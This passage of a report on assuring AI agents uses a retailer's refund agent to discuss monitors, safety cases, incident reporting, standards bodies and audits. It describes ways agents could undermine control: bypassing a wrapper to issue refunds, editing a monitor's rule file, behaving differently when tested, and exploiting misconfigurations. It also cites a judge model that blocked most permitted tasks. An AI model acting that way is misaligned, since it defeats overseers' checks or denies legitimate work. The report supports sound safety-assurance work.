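4. For updates sent over the air, the maker must tell the owner, make sure the car has enough power to finish, and return the car to the old version or a safe state if the update fails.

The retailer could easily copy the last step. Ongoing conversations would stay on the old model, and new ones would move to the new model a few at a time. The old model would remain available as a fallback for as long as the supplier offered it.

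The check on what an update affects is harder to copy because it depends on what the assessor approved. If the approval covers the agent's overall behaviour, every new model affects it, and the retailer has to go back to the assessor each time. If it covers only the wrapper, rules and permissions, a new model might not affect it at all. The approval would then last, but it would cover much less of what customers care about.

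### What survives a new model

The effect of a change depends on the kind of evidence, as a comparison of a new model with a new tool shows:

| Evidence | New model | New tool |
|---|---|---|
| Proof about the wrapper | Still holds, if it allowed for any request | Repeat with the tool included |
| Review of the rules against the policy | Still holds, except where a rule relies on the model's judgement | Look for actions that no rule covers |
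| Failure rate in test conversations | Measure again | Measure again |
| Attempts to break the agent | Repeat | Repeat |
| Hazard analysis | Severity mostly holds, but estimates of frequency lapse | Redo both |
| Tests of stopping halfway | Repeat, since the steps may come in a different order | Repeat |

The main argument for placing assurance in the monitor is that it reduces the cost of retesting when the model changes. Suppose the retailer wants at most one forbidden refund per million conversations and relies on the model alone. At the prices used earlier, it needs three million clean test conversations for every new model, which cost $300,000. If a proven wrapper blocks forbidden refunds, the retailer might accept one misleading answer in 10,000 from the model and test only for that, which takes 30,000 clean conversations and costs $3,000. With four new models a year, the annual testing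 bill is $12,000 instead of $1.2 million.

The saving is real, but a new model can weaken the wrapper's protection even though the proof about the wrapper still holds. The proof assumes that every refund goes through the wrapper, and a more capable model may find a way to issue refunds without it that the old model never tried. The retailer therefore has to search for such routes again each time it replaces the model.

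Some rules also rely on the model to supply facts. In Agent-C, the agent itself records that a customer has agreed. If the new model records agreement more readily than the old one did, the wrapper will allow refunds that customers never agreed to, and every check will still pass. The retailer can avoid this by having customers press a button to agree, which changing the model doesn't affect.

A new model may also overload the fallback. If the wrapper blocked 1% of 10,000 daily conversations under the old model and blocks 5% under the new one, the clerks get 500 cases a day instead of 100. None of these problems affects the proof, so the argument works well for tool calls whose facts come from outside the model. It does not cover misleading replies, which need entirely new evidence for each new model.

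### Qualifying the monitor

A monitor that carries this much of the assurance needs evidence of its own. A monitor aboard an aircraft would count as aircraft software rather than as a tool, so DO-330 is only an analogy here. It is a useful one because the standard grades tools by the damage their mistakes could do. Level 1 is the strictest:

| What the tool's mistake could do | Software level A | B | C | D |
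|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an error into the aircraft's software | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Miss an error, when developers also rely on the tool to skip other checks | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Miss an error, with no other checks skipped | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A monitor that only blocks calls belongs in the bottom row, or in the middle row if the retailer relies on it to test the model less. The retailer saved its $1.2 million by reducing testing in this way. A monitor that rewrites calls belongs in the top row because it could introduce errors of its own.

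Pothon explains that at level 5, users can qualify a tool without any information from its maker, by showing that it meets their requirements in normal operation. At level 4, the requirements must describe every function of the tool, and somebody must verify that the tool complies. A deterministic checker always gives the same verdict on the same trace, so the retailer can meet both standards by writing down what the checker should allow and block, then testing or proving that it does so.

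Pothon also describes how developers can come to rely more on a tool after using it. They first qualify it at level 5 and keep all their other checks. If their records later show that some of those checks never found an error, they can use that history to apply for level 4 and drop those checks. The retailer could start by having clerks review every refund that the monitor allows, then ask to end the reviews if the clerks find nothing wrong for a year. That history would be less convincing after a change of model, since the clerks might have found nothing only because the old model rarely tried a bad refund.

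A language model that judges whether replies are misleading cannot yet qualify in this way, because nobody can fully describe what it does and a small change in wording may change its verdict. The retailer can measure how many misleading replies the model misses in normal conversations. That measurement doesn't cover conversations with fraudsters, even though it might appear sufficient for level 5. In Ray's tests, a short false note made most of the judges miss far more violations.

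In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA suggested another way to deal with tools like this. It said that tools "whose outputs are fully and independently verified may not require qualification", while tools whose outputs people rely on without such checks should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. EASA was discussing AI tools that approved aviation organisations use, which differ from runtime monitors, but the principle also applies to some of the retailer's tools. If a language model writes a proof about the wrapper and a conventional program checks every step, only the checking program needs qualification.

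The same reasoning doesn't help much with replies. If a clerk read every reply before the customer did, the judge would need no qualification, but it would save no work. If clerks read only one reply in a hundred, the judge's output would not be fully verified.

### A judge built on the agent's own model

Independence is also hard to achieve. DO-330 comes with notes on using a qualified tool to check the output of an unqualified one, which is close to what a monitor does. According to Pothon, one concern is that a single error might affect both tools. Developers can reduce that risk by using separate teams, separate development processes or different technical approaches, and they should look out for shared components such as software libraries. They must also stop the unqualified tool from interfering with the qualified one. (A coding agent that can edit its monitor's rule file would fail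 that condition immediately.)

A judge built on the agent's own model has almost everything in common with the agent. Suppose the agent misleads one customer in 1,000, and the judge misses 5% of misleading replies in a general test. If the two fail independently, one reply in 20,000 is misleading and goes undetected. But if the agent misled the customer because the model gets the returns policy wrong, the judge probably gets it wrong too. If the judge misses 80% of the agent's mistakes, one reply in 1,250 is misleading and goes undetected, 16 times as many.

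Using another company's model as the judge helps, though perhaps less than hoped. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the errors of hundreds of language models and found that, on one set of questions, two models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. Larger and more accurate models had strongly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. The retailer should therefore test a judge on mistakes this agent has made, since a general test gives little information about them.

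If the agent and the judge share a model, an update changes both at once. The retailer's evidence about the judge then no longer applies, just when the retailer needs the judge to test the new agent. The retailer would do better to keep the judge on the old version until it has tested the new one on replies that people have graded.

### Expiry conditions for instructions

All these procedures depend on somebody noticing a change. In June 2026, Zietsman proposed that the documents governing an AI system, such as a system prompt or a coding agent's instruction file, should state when they stop being valid and who must review them. The expiry condition can be a date or an event, such as a new model or a large change to the data the agent retrieves. Zietsman also suggests that a document should expire when an assumption behind it turns out to be false, but regards this idea as less developed.

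The conditions for the refund agent could be short. Its prompt might expire when the supplier changes the model, anyone adds a tool, or the returns policy changes, or on 30 June, whichever comes first. The head of customer service would be responsible for the review.

Expiry conditions seem to be rare. Zietsman scored 34 governing documents on five criteria for structural quality and found that 37% fell below the threshold. A later version raised the threshold and added two criteria, including one for expiry conditions. Under that version, 32 of the 34 documents failed. None of them had an expiry condition.

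Zietsman promotes PromptQ, the framework used for scoring, and the paper acknowledges that finding a gap with it doesn't show that it measures the right things. The failure rates therefore depend heavily on one person's idea of a good document. The finding that the files lack expiry conditions is more convincing because anyone can check it by reading them, although 34 files are a small sample. Nobody has yet shown that documents with expiry conditions lead to fewer failures.

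An expiry condition in a prompt also does nothing by itself, as Zietsman accepts. Auditors can check it and people can use it to decide when to review the document, but they may ignore it. The retailer could enforce the simpler conditions in code, for example by having the wrapper block refunds if the model's version is not on an approved list. It would then need enough clerks to take over refunds, because all automatic refunds would stop at once if the supplier withdrew the approved version at short notice.

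## Who writes the standards and who checks compliance

An insurer that reads the retailer's proofs and test results still has to decide whether to believe them. In the aviation, car and medical-device industries, someone other than the designer usually checks at least part of the evidence. That person may be a civil servant, a private auditor or a colleague of the engineers who built the product.

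### Aircraft, medical devices and cars

The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to examine every document behind a new airliner, so US law lets it delegate much of the work to the manufacturer's staff. At Boeing, for example, selected employees decide on the FAA's behalf whether parts of a design meet the rules, while the FAA supervises them and keeps some decisions. These employees know the aircraft better than most outsiders would, but they have a conflict of interest because Boeing pays them.

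The FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing by late 2016, according to the US transport department's inspector general. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed checks were adequate. The responsible FAA office had about 45 people to oversee some 1,500 at Boeing. A US House committee's final report on the aircraft (2020) cited an internal Boeing survey of staff who did delegated certification work. Of those who replied, 39% had perceived potential undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

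In December 2020, Congress tightened the rules on the FAA's delegation of certification work to manufacturers but did not end it. The FAA must now review a manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond before it delegates findings about critical design features. An AI company has a similar conflict of interest when its own safety team approves its agents, but no regulator appoints or supervises that team.

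In the European Union, private organisations called notified bodies check most medical devices above the lowest risk class. National authorities designate them, but the manufacturer chooses one and pays its fees. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with industrial silicone for years while a notified body, TÜV Rheinland, certified its quality system. The auditors announced their visits, and the company hid the evidence before they arrived. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. EU law now requires an unannounced audit at least once every five years.

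In the United States, the FDA's own staff review most of the devices that need review. The maker usually has to show that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. This is quicker than judging each device from scratch, but it requires a suitable predecessor. The first refund agent reviewed under such a scheme would not have one.

Car regulators differ mainly in timing, with European authorities approving a type before sale and American ones mostly checking afterwards. Either check can fail if the product behaves differently during a test. In about 11 million diesel cars, Volkswagen installed software that recognised official emissions tests and fully controlled emissions only during them. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by measuring emissions on ordinary roads with portable equipment. An AI agent that recognises a test can cause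 the same problem even if nobody intended it, so its assessor needs records of real conversations as well as test results.

### Safety cases and UL 4600

Most of these checks compare a product with a list of requirements. In a safety case, the developer must instead argue, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas platforms after an explosion on one of them, Piper Alpha, killed 167 people in 1988.

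Part of a safety case for the refund agent might look like this:

- **Main claim:** at most one refund in a million goes to somebody who isn't entitled to it.
- Every refund goes through the wrapper. The evidence is an inspection of the agent's permissions and a nightly comparison with the payment company's records.
- The wrapper pays only when its rules allow it. The evidence is the formal proof.
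- The rules match the retailer's policy. The evidence is a hazard analysis and a review by somebody who knows the business.
- The facts that the rules use are accurate. The evidence is an audit of the warehouse's records.

Setting the argument out this way makes its weakest part easier to find. If the warehouse wrongly records one return in 10,000 as received, the main claim is false no matter how good the proof is.

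UL 4600 applies the safety-case approach to driverless cars and other autonomous products. UL, a US safety organisation, published the first edition in 2020, based on a draft by a team that included the safety engineer Philip Koopman. The standard lists topics for the safety case to cover, from unusual road users to maintenance, and grades them from mandatory to recommended. It doesn't prescribe a design, specific tests or a pass mark. An assessor who is independent of the project, though not necessarily of the company, checks the case.

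Developers must also choose safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken in service that can show a claim is no longer true. For the refund agent, one indicator would be the number of payments missing from the wrapper's log.

This flexibility suits agents because nobody has settled how to build them safely. But it makes results hard to compare, since two retailers can satisfy the same standard with different main claims.

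A safety case can also end up merely justifying what everyone already believes. A Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who wrote its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. They left about 40% of the hazards "open", and the company acting as independent adviser approved the work anyway. In other work on assurance, Bloomfield and Rushby would require developers to search for "defeaters", specific reasons why the argument might be wrong, and record how they dealt with each one.

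### Learning from accidents

Standards improve when the people who write them learn what went wrong under the previous version. In the United States, the NTSB investigates air accidents separately from the FAA. The NTSB can't change the rules, but the Department of Transportation must reply to each of its recommendations within 90 days. Pilots and mechanics can also report near-misses confidentially to a system that NASA has run since 1976, and the FAA usually waives penalties for accidental violations that they report promptly.

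Elsewhere, manufacturers have to report incidents involving their own products. The FDA generally gives device makers 30 days to report a death, a serious injury or a malfunction that could cause one. Since 2021, the US road safety regulator has required reports of certain crashes involving automated driving. Such reports are useful only if they are complete. After a 2023 crash in San Francisco, Cruise's first reports left out that its taxi had dragged a pedestrian, and Cruise later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

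For AI, reporting duties mostly fall on the companies that build the largest models. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), New York will require these companies from January 2027 to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California already requires reports within 15 days. A retailer whose agent leaks addresses may have duties under privacy law, but the New York and California laws don't require it to explain what the agent did.

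In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. ("Super intelligence" is now the US government's term for AI.) The document defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. An unauthorised financial transaction can qualify. The document also defines a near-miss, which none of the state deadlines mentioned above covers.

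However, an action doesn't count as uninstructed if an attacker directed it. If a fraudster persuades the refund agent to send money to a stranger's gift card, that is not a control incident, although it may be a cybersecurity incident. The distinction helps investigators determine whether a model acted on its own, but a standards body that collected only control incidents would miss the frauds a retailer most needs to learn from.

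Responsibility for reporting is also unclear. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises a May meeting of more than 400 people and lists the division of responsibilities among model developers, deployers and users as future work. In the refund agent's case, the retailer has the customer's complaint, the platform has the tool log, and only the model's supplier can compare the failure with those at other retailers.

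### What NIST has published for agents

NIST, the US standards and measurement institute, began its agent programme on 17 February 2026 with *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. The initiative helps industry write standards and gain influence in international bodies, supports open-source protocols, and researches agents' security and identity. Its stated aims include public trust and American dominance in AI. Because it is a programme for producing standards, a company such as a retailer can't comply with it.

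The October key practices are more concrete. They are voluntary and mainly concern organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though they may also apply to those that deploy them. Several recommendations resemble parts of the proposal for specifications and monitors:

- Give the agent instructions that state the scope of its task and any restrictions.
- Limit its access to what the task needs, where possible with a strict list of permitted network connections.
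- Write a policy that sets the response to defined situations, and build the means to enforce it automatically.
- Monitor for unexpected activity, and validate the monitors.
- Work with independent external auditors and evaluators.

The document also says developers should expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations often, so a written scope alone would not satisfy it. That seems right, given the incidents with the Claude models.

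Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that the guidance warns against relying solely on other AI systems to restrain a model under test. Chris Painter, president of the evaluator METR, had told Congress earlier that month that leading companies relied almost entirely on such systems because their agents produce too much data for people to read. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that NIST's playbook leaves victims exposed. The key practices recommend channels for outsiders to report harm and coordination with affected parties, but following them is voluntary.

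NIST's other work on agents covers narrower subjects. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continues a series on how agents identify themselves and obtain permission to act. A monitor needs each agent's identity and permissions when several agents share one tool. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft, open for comment until 18 December, that classifies attacks on agents and the defences against them. In June, NIST (2026) also announced a proof that extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems. NIST says the proof supports continuous monitoring and updating of AI systems. Such a result would favour runtime checks over a single approval before release, but it would not show which checks are good enough.

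### International and European standards

Subcommittee 42 of the joint ISO and IEC technical committee writes the international AI standards, including ISO/IEC 42001 on management systems. In 2025 it added ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the organisations that audit companies against 42001. Its draft on system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, may matter more for runtime verification, because an assessor can check a sequence of actions only if it was recorded.

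The equivalent European committee is JTC 21, which the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC run jointly. It is writing the harmonised standards for high-risk systems under the EU AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first of them, on the quality management systems of companies that provide high-risk AI. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect as a harmonised standard to 14 October.

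Like ISO/IEC 42001, EN 18286 sets requirements for the provider's organisation, covering governance, documentation and control throughout the system's life. The breast-implant scandal shows the risk of relying on certification to this kind of standard alone.

Other drafts deal more directly with the agent's behaviour. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, list drafts on risk management, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. They expect the cybersecurity standard to address where developers should enforce an agent's privileges, and argue for enforcing them outside the language model. That would favour using the wrapper over instructions in a prompt. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and its cybersecurity draft, *prEN 18282*, both went out for comment in May. Publication of the cybersecurity standard is forecast for January 2027.

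Neither the Act nor these drafts use "agent" as a legal category. Nannini and colleagues consider this deliberate, because a law about AI systems in general doesn't need a new definition whenever the technology changes. They also conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways that can't be traced can't currently meet the Act's essential requirements, which gives providers a strong reason to keep traces.

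The refund agent probably falls outside most of these standards. Nannini and colleagues classify a customer-service agent that processes refunds as subject to transparency duties under the Act and to privacy law. They classify it as high-risk if it takes part in certain decisions, such as those about credit or insurance. Even then, the Act lets providers of most high-risk systems of this kind assess themselves, without a notified body.

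### Other public programmes and private schemes

The International Telecommunication Union, the UN's digital agency, is at an earlier stage. On 9 July it launched a focus group to develop frameworks for keeping agents identifiable, accountable and under human control (Constantin, 2026, *UN's digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy*). A focus group gathers experts before anyone drafts a formal standard.

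The Australian Government has gone further for its own agencies with an addendum on AI agents to its AI technical standard. Agencies must continuously monitor individual agents and how they interact with their surroundings. The suggested checks cover whether an agent follows predefined rules, whether it stays within its permissions, and the order of its actions. Agencies should also set up a "control tower", a central system that shows which agents are running and what they are doing. The addendum leaves each agency to decide how to express the rules and how many violations are too many.

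Private schemes can move faster. In 2025 the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, which companies can combine with insurance. It covers security, safety, reliability, privacy and accountability, and certification involves an outside audit and repeated technical tests. Insurers lose money if certified agents cause many claims, so they have reason to want strict tests, but the scheme earns more by certifying more agents.

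Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM) is an open specification that Herman Errico proposed in February 2026. It describes a system that intercepts each action before it runs, takes into account earlier events in the session, applies a policy, and keeps a tamper-evident record. AARM is the closest of the texts discussed here to a standard for runtime enforcement.

The table compares what the texts ask for.

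| Text | Status | Behaviour specification | Runtime checks | Measured evidence | Independent assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, NSA and CISA key practices | Published October 2026, voluntary | Task scope in instructions, plus a control policy | Monitoring and automated enforcement | Tests of controls and monitors | Recommended |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published 2023, voluntary | No | General monitoring | Company chooses the measures | Optional certification |
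| EN 18286 | Adopted July 2026, legal effect from October | No | Procedures for monitoring after release | Procedures for testing | Not usually required by the Act |
| Other JTC 21 drafts | Risk and cybersecurity drafts out for comment since May 2026 | Expected limits on privileges | Logging and human oversight | Accuracy and robustness | Not usually required by the Act |
| ITU focus group | Launched July 2026 | No text yet | No text yet | No text yet | No text yet |
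| Australia's addendum | Published for government agencies | Predefined rules and permissions | Continuous monitoring required | Ongoing testing, no common threshold | Not part of the monitoring statement |
| AIUC-1 | Launched 2025 | Policies and limits on tool use | Some technical controls | Repeated tests | Required for certification |
| AARM | Published February 2026 | Policy for each action | Required before each action | Conformance of the monitor, no failure rate for the agent | Not required |

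None of these documents combines a machine-checkable specification, enforcement while the agent runs, a stated failure rate and a mandatory outside assessor. A retailer could approximate this by combining several of them, for example AARM for the monitor and AIUC-1 for the audit, but it would still have to write the refund rules itself and decide how many failures to accept.

### Auditors for the largest AI companies

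Governments are meanwhile arranging checks on the companies that supply the models. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

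An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes this requirement as a first for a US state. A bill in the New York State Assembly, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), would have outside verifiers examine developers' compliance with safety and transparency requirements, and bar a developer's affiliates from serving as verifiers. MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026) reports that two California legislators are coordinating bills on standards for such assessments.

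The standard used in an audit matters as much as who the auditor is. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* objects to New York's existing law because the law checks developers against their own safety frameworks. A company can then comply easily by promising little. The refund agent would present the same problem if the retailer's policy set no limit on refunds, because an auditor could find the agent compliant whatever amount it refunded.

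Some proposals would have outsiders test the models themselves. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by Fathom, a group that campaigns for such testing, compares it to a crash test. The proposals differ over what happens after a bad result. Under one bill, attorneys general could ask a court to stop a dangerous deployment. Anthropic's proposal would let the government block or deter one, while OpenAI's would give the government a more advisory role.

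Companies might also accept checks in exchange for legal protection. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes proposals that would give companies some immunity from claims if they prove they follow safety standards. This could encourage retailers to buy better evidence, but it would also make weak standards more harmful. If an assessor mistakenly certified an agent, a customer who lost money to it might have less chance of recovering the loss.

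The UK is trying to build a profession of AI assessors before requiring anyone to use them. Its *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap* (2025) plans a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills assessors need, which could lead to professional certification. It also promises an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. The government considered it too early to certify the assessments themselves, partly because the standards behind them were immature.

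CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that outside assessors can reduce conflicts of interest, but that it is still notoriously hard to build a test that measures what they want to know. This is a reason for caution about all these plans, because an independent auditor with a poor test will still get a poor answer.

### METR's review of Anthropic

In October 2026, METR published an outside review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (its models having aims it didn't intend) was low as of July.

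METR's best guess was that the claim was true, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

In safety-case terms, METR accepted the main claim but rejected much of the argument for it. A pass/fail audit would have hidden this. This matters for the next model because improved capabilities can remove the protection METR found most convincing. Better safeguards might still work, but someone would have to retest them.

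The review also shows why assessors need confidential evidence. Anthropic withheld some examples from the public version of its report, and after seeing them, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But outsiders have to trust METR's account of material they can't see.

METR could criticise Anthropic's evidence but had no power to stop it from releasing a model. Johnson also reports complaints that Anthropic and OpenAI depend too much on a few little-known research organisations, including METR, and should use more established cybersecurity firms. Such firms could investigate a break-in well, but it is less clear that they have more experience of judging a model's aims. More assessors would make each company less dependent on any one. METR showed little sign of trying to please Anthropic in its October review.

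### Setting standards early or waiting

Illinois's auditors will need criteria by 2028, and retailers are already buying agents. Without a common standard, each buyer has to write its own questions, and suppliers can answer in whatever form makes their products look best. Early agreement on what to record would also save money, because suppliers could build the recording into their products from the start.

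The strongest reason to delay writing a standard is that it can preserve early mistakes. RTCA published DO-178B in 1992 and didn't replace it until 2011. A standard for agents written in 2025 might reasonably have required a second language model to approve every tool call. That arrangement later blocked three-quarters of permitted tasks in the ContrAgent tests, but by then companies would have bought the software and assessors would have learned to check for it.

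Vendors may also shape a standard to suit products they already sell. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found that more than half of the 143 JTC 21 members it counted came from companies or consultancies. Bram Vranken, a researcher at the group, is quoted in Euronews (2025) calling the delegation of public policymaking on AI to a private body "deeply problematic". He is concerned that these standards now cover fundamental rights and fairness as well as technical matters. The European Commission replied in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that transparency is a key principle of standard-setting and part of the mandatory code of conduct.

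That reply didn't settle the matter. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, looked into public access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. On 27 November 2026, the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that the Commission had been asked to ensure more transparency. Vendors know most about how agents fail, so excluding them wouldn't solve the problem. Publishing who proposed each requirement would at least let a retailer see whether the proposer of a required monitor also sells it.

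Safety work can also become a checklist exercise, as the Nimrod case shows. A company may spend its safety budget on documents that an auditor can count, while nobody tests whether the agent can be tricked into issuing an improper refund. An assessor can reduce this risk by choosing some of the tests and keeping them secret until the audit.

The slow pace of standard-setting is harder to fix. The Commission requested the European standards in May 2023, according to Euronews, and CEN-CENELEC adopted the first one 38 months later. A retailer that changed AI models four times a year would have used about a dozen in that time. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the Act won't take full effect until 2028.

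CEN and CENELEC have tried to develop standards faster. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that some drafts may skip the final vote if the earlier round of comments ends in approval. The two bodies then hold any comments from that round for the next version, so a known fault could remain in the published text. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) adds that they postponed new AI proposals outside the Commission's request until the consultation on the requested standards had finished. This would probably have delayed a separate standard for agents.

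These objections apply less to some parts of a standard than to others. The duties to log every tool call, name the person responsible for a rule, report near-misses and state the assumptions behind a proof don't depend on this year's model, so committees could agree on them now. Test sets, acceptable error rates and preferred monitor designs will change faster, and belong in a separate document that a smaller group can revise every few months. UL 4600 went through three editions between 2020 and 2023, so a consensus standard doesn't have to stay fixed for 19 years. But frequent revision creates another problem, because a retailer certified under the March edition may have to show an insurer in June that the certificate still applies.
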